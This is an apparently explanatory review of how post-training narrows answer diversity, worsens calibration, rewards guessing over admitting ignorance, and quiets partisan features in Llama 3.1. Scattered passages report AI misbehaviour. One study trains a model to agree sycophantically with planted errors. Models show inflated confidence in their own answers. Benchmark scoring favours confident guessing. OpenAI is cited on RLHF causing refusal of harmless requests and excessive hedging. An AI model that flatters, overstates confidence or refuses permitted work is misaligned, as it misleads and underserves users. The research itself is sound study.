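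If eight of the 16 answers are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated text, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the rest are zero, so V is 2. If all 16 answers are unrelated, V is 16.

V can be near 2 when the 16 answers are all slight variations on one answer, so it isn't a literal count of distinct answers. For example, if every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.88, V is about 1.9. Fifteen identical answers and one unrelated answer have nearly the same average distance, 0.125, but a V of only about 1.3.

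Both measures also depend on what the embedding network captures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converge on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. It criticises earlier work for relying on lexical and embedding measures.

### The losses at each stage

The figures below are averages over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance.

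| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7% | 93% |

The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a grade-school math test, the number for the final Think model was 1.3, so its 16 solutions differed little in meaning.

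The loss of variety is hard to see from the wording. A length-adjusted measure of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose on average. For stories, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model told more similar stories with more varied wording. GPT-4.1 mini rated its stories better than the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

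On PRISM, a set of value-laden questions, the embedding distance between the Think line's answers fell by 78%, but a classifier that looks for contradictions still found slightly more contradiction than agreement between them. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or inconsistency.

RL-Zero's 93% may be high simply because training barely changed the models. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on a single try, compared with 56% for the base model, and their stories were about as good as the base model's. But longer training on code raised one variant's single-try score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its answers there were no less varied than the base model's. This is only one model on one test, but it shows that a large gain from reinforcement learning need not reduce the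 overall spread of answers.

### Data and method

Earlier studies tended to attribute the loss of variety to a particular algorithm. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found little loss at SFT and placed the collapse at DPO. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, produced answers with a single meaning. On the same test, Olmo 3's Think line lost 66% of its variety at SFT and 13% at DPO, while its Instruct line lost 8% at SFT and 48% at DPO. Both lines used the same methods in the same order, so the method alone can't explain where the loss occurs.

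The best evidence that data matters comes from the Instruct line. Its SFT started, unusually, from a model that had already lost most of its variety in an earlier round of SFT. This second round used broader data and recovered a median of 40% of the variety the first had removed. If SFT always narrowed a model, the second round would have narrowed it further.

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think data was narrow because only two related models had written it. But no run changed only the number of teachers, since the reasoning traces, mix of topics and starting weights also differed. The two lines also finished at nearly the same level of variety, so the data may have affected when variety was lost more than how much remained.

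Direct tests of SFT support the view that training data affects how varied a model's answers are. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to social surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched. Before this training, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those from human respondents. With enough survey data, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and SFT on human solutions moved both groups towards the human level.

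Springer, Advani and colleagues found that more SFT data had the opposite effect in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026). They asked models for stories and recorded how much features such as the setting, genre and main character's name varied. The stories became less varied when models were trained on more instruction examples or fitted those examples more closely. The two studies are compatible because SFT moved models towards the variety of their training data in both, and survey answers from thousands of people vary much more than typical instruction data.

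This may also explain an effect of model size, since a larger model can fit a narrow set of examples more exactly. Springer and colleagues compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights for Qwen2.5 and from 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3. Larger base models told more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models told less varied ones, a trend that the benchmark NoveltyBench had reported first. This comparison can't establish the cause by itself because the official versions differ from their base models in more than SFT, but the researchers' own SFT runs support the same explanation.

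### Turning off the reasoning

The Think models differ from the Instruct models in training, but they also write out a chain of thought before answering, which might itself lead every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each Think answer with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer immediately.

On GSM8K, single-try accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but the embedding distance stayed at about 0.05. On 12 of the 15 tasks, the distance rose by less than 0.05 or fell. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the trained weights and that a user can't undo it by switching off the reasoning.

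Their further claim that no task recovered its variety is too strong. In their own results, the distance for summaries of Reddit posts doubled without reasoning, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it more than doubled for one of the two sets of news summaries. But the share of Reddit summaries that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the recovered variety probably consisted of poor summaries.

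For most tasks, then, the format of the answer does not explain the loss of variety, so differences in training are the more likely cause. But the test removed only the reasoning block and left the chat template in place. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the template's role markers themselves make answers to open-ended prompts less varied, even at a high temperature. Some of the gap between base and post-trained models may therefore come from those markers.

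### Fewer wrong answers and fewer kinds of right answer

Users lose nothing when a model's answers become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. A model that gives 16 different wrong totals for a bill is more diverse than one that gives the right total every time. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance over all the answers and then over only the correct ones. If the distance also falls among the correct answers, fewer mistakes can't be the only reason the model's answers became less varied.

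| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

These shares are less certain than the order of the tasks. The paper's averages for the final Think model imply shares of about 95% on IFEval, 70% on mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The base model's figures also cover only problems it answered correctly at least twice, which are probably the easier ones.

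Still, the contrast between tasks is large. On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was in programs that didn't work, while on IFEval most of it was in answers that followed the instructions but differed in other ways. Stories and questions about values can't be tested this way, because no program can sort the answers into right and wrong.

### Sixteen tries and the dispute over new ability

The GSM8K results also show that the models differ much less when they get 16 tries than when they get one. On a single try, the base model solved 56% of the problems and the final Think model solved 93%. On pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers is right, every model scored between 94% and 97%.

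Repeated tries help so much because a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent try solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in six will solve it at least once in 16 tries about 95% of the time. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The Think model gained only 0.4 percentage points this way, because its 16 answers to a problem were nearly always the same.

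This kind of result is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only concentrates probability on answers that the base model could already produce. The second view is often called sharpening.

The sharpening view has support beyond GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that base models overtake RLVR-trained ones when both get many tries. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Choice of Divergence* that RLVR often raises accuracy on one try while lowering it over many. If training had mainly added abilities, the trained model should have stayed ahead however many tries both got.

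In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie tested whether sharpening alone could produce the gains. They trained small instruction-tuned models with the same algorithm and two different rewards. One was for correct answers, and the other was the starting model's log probability for the answer, so that training made likely answers more likely. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 66.9% with the correctness reward. With the sharpening reward, it peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, because the most probable texts tend to be very short. On harder competition problems with a newer model, the correctness reward did consistently better.

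The two rewards can have opposite effects. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the right answer with probability 0.3, and another wrong answer with probability 0.1. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them, which is a form of sharpening, lowers the right answer's probability to 0.20, because sharpening helps only when the model's most probable answer is already right. A reward of 1 for the right answer, with β = 0.5, raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.76.

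Mittal and colleagues therefore show that the reward supplies information that the model's confidence doesn't. Their experiment doesn't show that training creates solutions the starting model could never have sampled, because that model could already sample the right answer in the example.

The HumanEval results seem to give more support to the idea that training adds new ability. The Olmo 3 base model solved 14% of the problems in 16 tries, while the RL-Zero model with longer code training solved 90%. Part of that gain may be due to format, because the base model's accuracy on this test is 1.6% in one of the paper's analyses and 18% in another. Sixteen tries are also too few to show that the base model lacks an ability, since a solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try would appear in only about 1.6% of sets of 16 tries.

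As with the superficial alignment hypothesis, much of the disagreement is about how large a rise in probability should count as a new ability. These experiments also used models with three to seven billion weights, so they are weak evidence about much larger models trained for longer.

### How the objective itself narrows the output

Some narrowing would occur even if training worked perfectly. For preference training or RLVR with a KL penalty, the ideal result is the re-weighted distribution π* derived earlier. Dividing its value for one answer by its value for another gives

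π*(y_1|x) / π*(y_2|x) = [ π0(y_1|x) / π0(y_2|x) ] · exp( [ r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2) ] / β )

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to explain the loss of variety. For two good answers, one nine times as likely as the other under the reference model, the table gives the ratio of the common answer's probability to the rare one's at the optimum.

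| β | Equal rewards | Common answer scores 0.1 more | Rare answer scores 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 : 1 | 9.9 : 1 | 8.1 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 : 1 | 24 : 1 | 3.3 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 : 1 | about 198,000 : 1 | 1 : about 2,400 |

In RLVR, every correct answer normally earns the same reward. The ratio then stays at 9:1 whatever the value of β, so weakening the KL penalty does not make the rare answer more likely relative to the common one. If the rewards differ slightly, a low β makes the model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even though the difference may only be noise in the reward model. A better training algorithm would not solve either problem, because it would only bring the model closer to the same optimum.

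GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward for answers that are good but rare. In the 9:1 case, a bonus of β log 9, or about 2.2β, would make the two answers equally likely. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this method increased diversity without lowering quality.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that methods which learn from a model's own samples also tend to concentrate on fewer answers in practice, even when the optimum would keep the ratio. They find a stronger effect in self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is given one correct answer and then scores the others. That correct answer is usually of the common kind, and the copy gives higher scores to answers that resemble it, so the 9:1 ratio can grow even at the optimum.

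This theory covers only part of what happened in Olmo 3. SFT has no reward, so the theory can't explain the Think line's 62% loss at that stage. It could apply to the Instruct line's loss at DPO, because DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Predictions conflict for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the missing penalty let the Think model recover answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. The Olmo 3 results don't settle the question, since one line gained 4% and the other lost 5%.

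### Raters who prefer the typical

A second proposed cause is bias in the preference data. According to Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Skobelev and colleagues, raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This is called typicality bias, and a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce it.

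Its effect is easy to add to the formula. Suppose a rater's score is the answer's quality q plus a bonus of α log π0(y|x) for familiar text. The optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(x,y)/β )

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers that start at a ratio of 9:1 end at 81:1. The ratio now grows despite equal quality because raters scored the familiar answer higher.

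Typicality bias is a better explanation for the variety lost at DPO than at SFT, where nobody compares answers. It has also inspired a remedy that needs no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and then draws one from the list. Springer and colleagues tested a similar approach by asking for several different stories in one conversation. The stories became more varied, but still less so than the base model's.

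### One long answer in place of several short ones

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) questions whether users lose much. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version open-ended and controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The chat model's answers were more alike, as other studies had found. On the controversial questions, they were about 11 times as long as the base model's. The base model usually answered yes or no, and different samples took different sides. The chat model more often presented both sides in one answer, and did so consistently.

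Some of the variety had moved from the set of answers into each single answer. Lake and colleagues call variety across answers distributional pluralism and variety within an answer Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Sixteen nearly identical replies that each give the case for and against a business plan would score low for variety on the Olmo 3 measures. Yet the owner might learn more from any one of them than from a base model's unqualified yes.

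To see whether useful content had disappeared, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the two models' answers. When a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer unhelpful. This is reasonable evidence that chat training mostly filtered out poor material. But GPT-4 was also trained on human preferences, so it may underrate the same unusual answers that preference training makes rare.

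A long answer also doesn't guarantee breadth. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, scored how well models' answers represent the range of viewpoints on a question, and the average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. The argument also works only where answers can be combined. A reply can list three objections to a plan, but someone who wants 16 different stories can't get them from one longer story.

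## Careful wording and calibrated confidence

When a reply sets out both sides in an even tone, the tone doesn't show whether its claims are true or how confident the model is in them, even though the reply reads like the work of a careful adviser. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "confidence" here.

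Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a model replies, "It probably opened in 1932, though sources may differ." Most readers take hedges like "probably" and "may differ" as a sign of doubt. The model may have given "1932" a token probability of 0.55, and if the user asks how sure it is, it may write "90%". Hedging, token probability and stated confidence all come from the same network, but nothing forces them to agree. Users usually see only the text. Many studies measure token probabilities instead, because a model computes them for every answer without being asked.

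### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

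ECE = Σ_m ( |B_m| / N ) · | acc(B_m) − conf(B_m) |

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The table gives a worked example with 20 invented answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.20 | 0.050 |
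| 95% | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.125, and the model is overconfident in every bin. If it had given all 20 answers a confidence of 70%, its ECE would be zero, because 14 of the 20 are right. But its confidence would then be useless for picking out the six wrong answers.

Two other measures detect this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score rises from 0.186 to 0.21 when every answer gets 70% confidence. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It falls from 0.77 to 0.5, the level expected by chance. ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins and which answers they include, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

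### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D with how often that option was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training as a whole, so the result can't show which stage was responsible.

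According to the same report, post-training also made GPT-4 much better at avoiding the common misconceptions tested by TruthfulQA. OpenAI warned, however, that RLHF could make its models refuse harmless requests or hedge too much when answering them. Post-training could therefore add hedges to a model's prose while making its probabilities less reliable.

Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. Much of the newer evidence comes from researchers working with models with public weights.

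### One answer in two places

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six such models on MMLU. Each was run as a base model, then post-trained without the chat template, then post-trained with it. The ECE values below cover the probabilities of all four options, including the ones the model didn't choose.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
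|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to the error and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 72.9% over the same steps, but the models' probabilities became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. The increase in error ranged from about 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, and in all three families it was greater for the smaller model.

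The researchers then asked each post-trained model how confident it was in an answer. They showed it a question with one of the four options as the answer. In one version, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it. In the other, the user supplied both the question and the answer. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when they asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

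| Measure of confidence | Average extra confidence in the assistant's answer | Average extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. When they stated their confidence as a percentage, the gap again varied by model, from 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B.

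Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead make the totals higher for the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as more likely to be right because it would presumably have written a different answer if it had low confidence in that one.

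The researchers put every answer option into the assistant's turn themselves, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the experiment shows the effect of an answer's position in the conversation. The prompts for percentages also used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the gap. Because three quarters of the answers were wrong, anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence would have tended to improve its ECE.

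Further tests reduce some of these worries. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options, with average gaps of 7.5 to 19.6 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ordinary MMLU questions, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three measures. A user can therefore get a somewhat better estimate by presenting the model's answer as their own text and asking how likely it is to be correct.

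Stated percentages were much less reliable than option probabilities in this study. For Qwen3 30B with the template, the ECE was 0.137 for option probabilities and 0.676 for the percentages it stated about answers. The design exaggerates the difference, because a model that answers "90%" to all four options automatically has an ECE of 0.65. Other researchers have found that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than option probabilities in post-trained models, so neither should be substituted for the other without testing.

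### Likelihood and reward

The training objectives suggest why post-training might harm calibration. Consider a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p, the average loss in pretraining or SFT on the correct answers is

−0.6 · log p − 0.4 · log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6, the calibrated value. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

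0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1. The probability of A then says nothing about the 40% of cases in which A is wrong. A KL penalty only softens this. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and β is 0.1, the formula for the optimum gives about 0.92.

Preference training may add to the problem through the reward model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not the replies are correct.

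*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, and its results fit this account. The base model and a version trained with SFT were better calibrated than a version trained with SFT and then DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compares.

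In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, or DPO. They then tested the copies on seven benchmarks, measuring confidence as either the probability of the chosen label or the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

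| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that SFT produces calibrated confidence and that reinforcement learning and DPO produce overconfidence. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and both GRPO and DPO lowered its ECE slightly, mostly by improving accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair a miscalibrated model. The Mistral comparison is better evidence that preference training can cause miscalibration. The SFT data also included the same kind of "Is this answer correct?" question as the test, so the repair may not carry over fully to other questions.

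Rewarding a model for agreeing with users might distort its confidence more than rewarding it for accuracy can. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The reward was +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 after ordinary SFT and 0.103 after the sycophantic training.

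Chance could easily produce these differences (p = 0.38 for the comparison with the starting model), so the data don't support the "collapse" in the title. They don't show that sycophantic rewards are harmless either, because training lasted only 750 steps and the model was already correcting two out of three planted errors in a small check before training. A standard correction to the finished models' probabilities, fitted on 200 questions with known answers, reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 on the remaining 800.

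### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from admitting when they don't know an answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

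Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. The second model scores 64 to the first model's 60, although it also makes 36 false statements. A developer who picks models by this score will pick the second.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Calibrated probabilities alone would not have prevented this. A model with no information could correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, and sampling would still produce one specific date with no sign of doubt. The researchers show that pretraining creates such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they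 expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but a reward based on accuracy alone discourages this. DAPO, for instance, gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer to a mathematical question.

Changing the score changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining costs nothing, a guess has an expected score of

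p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a cost of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a cost of 3 it is 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which models trained by RLVR earned a partial reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

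This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain. It doesn't show that their internal probabilities are wrong, because a model that always guesses could still correctly report 10% confidence when asked.

### Training that repairs calibration

If the reward is the cause of overconfidence, a different reward should be able to correct it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with GRPO to state a confidence p after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

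q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest at p = q. The model earns most by stating its actual chance of being right. A confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 when the answer is right and loses 0.81 when it is wrong.

On factual questions, the training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong, but the share of its wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

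Guo and colleagues also compared this reinforcement-learning method with simpler ones on five sets of factual questions, where the untrained model had an ECE of 0.357. Adjusting the temperature after training lowered it to between 0.166 and 0.185. Two kinds of SFT on confidence targets lowered it to 0.204 and 0.226 but made the answers less accurate, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.036. Xie and colleagues had found the reverse, with SFT doing best. The results probably differ because calibration depends on whether the training objective rewards accurate confidence, and either method can be set up to do that.

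Training barely changed the geometry of the activations where the model states its confidence, at any layer. Guo and colleagues infer that the pretrained model already contained a weak signal of its own reliability, and that training mainly improved how the model turned this signal into a number (the readout). They tested only factual questions, so the improvement might not extend to coding or to long tasks with tools.

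### What tone tells a reader

The same researchers trained another version of the model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. This training gives the marker a definite meaning, because using it earns more on average only when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about four in ten still came without one.

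Ordinary hedges such as "probably" and "it depends" aren't tied to such a threshold. They are informative only if they appear in a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, which a reader can't tell from a single reply. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. If it hedges on half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, an answer has an 80% chance of being right with or without a hedge. If it hedges on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones, a hedged answer is right 40% of the time and an unhedged one 90% of the time.

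Readers respond to how confident an answer sounds, whether or not it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant. The two researchers also count hedging on every answer as a calibration failure, because it gives readers no way to choose which answers to check.

A measured tone is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless someone has tested how a particular model's hedges relate to its errors. A prompt alone, such as URIAL, can produce the tone without supplying facts the model lacks, such as when a bridge opened. In the reply about the business plan, a reader could eventually check a forecast that the shop will break even in two years, and so learn how far to trust the model's "probably". There is no agreed way to mark the overall judgement of the plan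 right or wrong, so calibration is not yet well defined for that part of the reply.

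## Balanced political answers in Llama 3.1

Political questions, like questions about whether a business plan is good, usually have no agreed right answer. Developers can still train a model to answer them in a particular way, such as by describing several views of a disputed policy without arguing for one. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines what changes inside a model that has learned to do this. It compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024.

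### A partisan scale

The scale for the comparison comes from a companion paper. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran the post-trained model on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a probe at each of its 32 layers to predict the author's party from the activations. At layer 18, the probe found a direction ω that gives any activation vector h a partisan score:

s = h · ω

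Positive scores are on the Republican side. The probe separated the two parties' tweets well, with an AUROC of 0.935. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and many of the tweets had no political content. Still, the activations seem to carry more information about party than the model's answers.

Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences about disputed policies, history, science and everyday matters, and projected the layer-18 activations onto ω.

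| Partisan score | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The range shrank by a factor of more than four, but a range depends on only two prompts, and the base model's highest score is an outlier. That score came from the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes", about a conservative think tank. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would fall to about 0.20, still nearly three times the post-trained figure. The scores here narrowed across different prompts, whereas Olmo 3 lost variety across repeated answers to the same prompt.

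The text changed as well. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained model described a proposed reform that would give all citizens health coverage. But the base model took the liberal side on abortion, calling access a right, and it finished sentences about the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union as if it were writing for those organisations.

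The control prompt was "The best way to cook a steak is". The base model's answer was to sear the meat and finish it in the oven. The post-trained model's answer was that this is a matter of personal preference, followed by the start of a list of methods. Tam counts these answers as similar, and both do give practical advice. But the second has the same form as the political answers, which acknowledge that people differ and then list the options. The political neutrality may therefore come partly from a general style of answering that post-training also applies to nonpolitical prompts.

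### The silent policy features

To find out what lay behind the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ_i z_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, z_i is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and the autoencoder kept only 64 active for each input. Tam ranked the features by how much they helped to predict party, read the 30 tweets that activated each top-ranked feature most strongly, and picked five features with recognisable political content. One was active on tweets attacking President Biden, and another on tweets advocating progressive causes.

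In the base model, these five policy features fired sporadically. The anti-Biden feature fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt. A feature for social-justice advocacy fired on six prompts, although three of those were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the post-trained model, none of the five fired on any of the 84 prompts. That model used 244 different features across the whole set, compared with 706 in the base model.

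The direction ω still separates the two parties' tweets in the post-trained model, but the model's answers to the prompts don't take sides. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan structure from the model's output without erasing that structure. Other researchers have reported this pattern for toxicity and safety training.

ω appears to pick up style as well as party, so the scores need careful interpretation. If they measured only partisanship, the post-trained model's neutral answers, with a mean of 0.169, should sound more Republican than tweets by Republicans in Congress, which average 0.080. Tam split the model's mean into 0.114 from the constant b, 0.041 from the features and 0.013 from the autoencoder's error. Most of the features' share came from a single feature that responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal phrasing. Of the 20 tweets Tam examined for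 that feature, 18 were by Republicans.

Tam attributes the constant part to the average position of the congressional tweets. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two parties' averages are −0.086 and 0.080, and the overall average must lie between them.

### Disconnected or merely quiet?

The probe learned ω from the post-trained model, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores on ω may not measure partisanship. A probe trained on the base model's own activations could show whether an equivalent direction existed before post-training. Without one, the study shows that the post-trained model represents partisanship, but not how much of that representation came from the base model. The autoencoder probably has the same limitation, since its policy features have the same numbers as those in the companion paper, whose autoencoders were trained on the post-trained model.

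Tam also doesn't report whether the post-trained model received the prompts inside a chat template. If it did, every prompt would have ended with the same marker, and activations read at that marker would tend to be similar whatever the subject. This alone could narrow the range of scores and reduce the number of active features. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the same two models and notes that the base version has no template. It addresses part of the problem by also running the post-trained model with the wording used for the base model.

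A further check would be to project the 84 prompts onto directions unrelated to politics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses similar reasoning when it tests whether a probe that separates food from technology does as well as one that detects political sensitivity. If the spread of Tam's scores shrank as much along unrelated directions, the narrowing would be a general effect of post-training or of the template, not one specific to partisanship.

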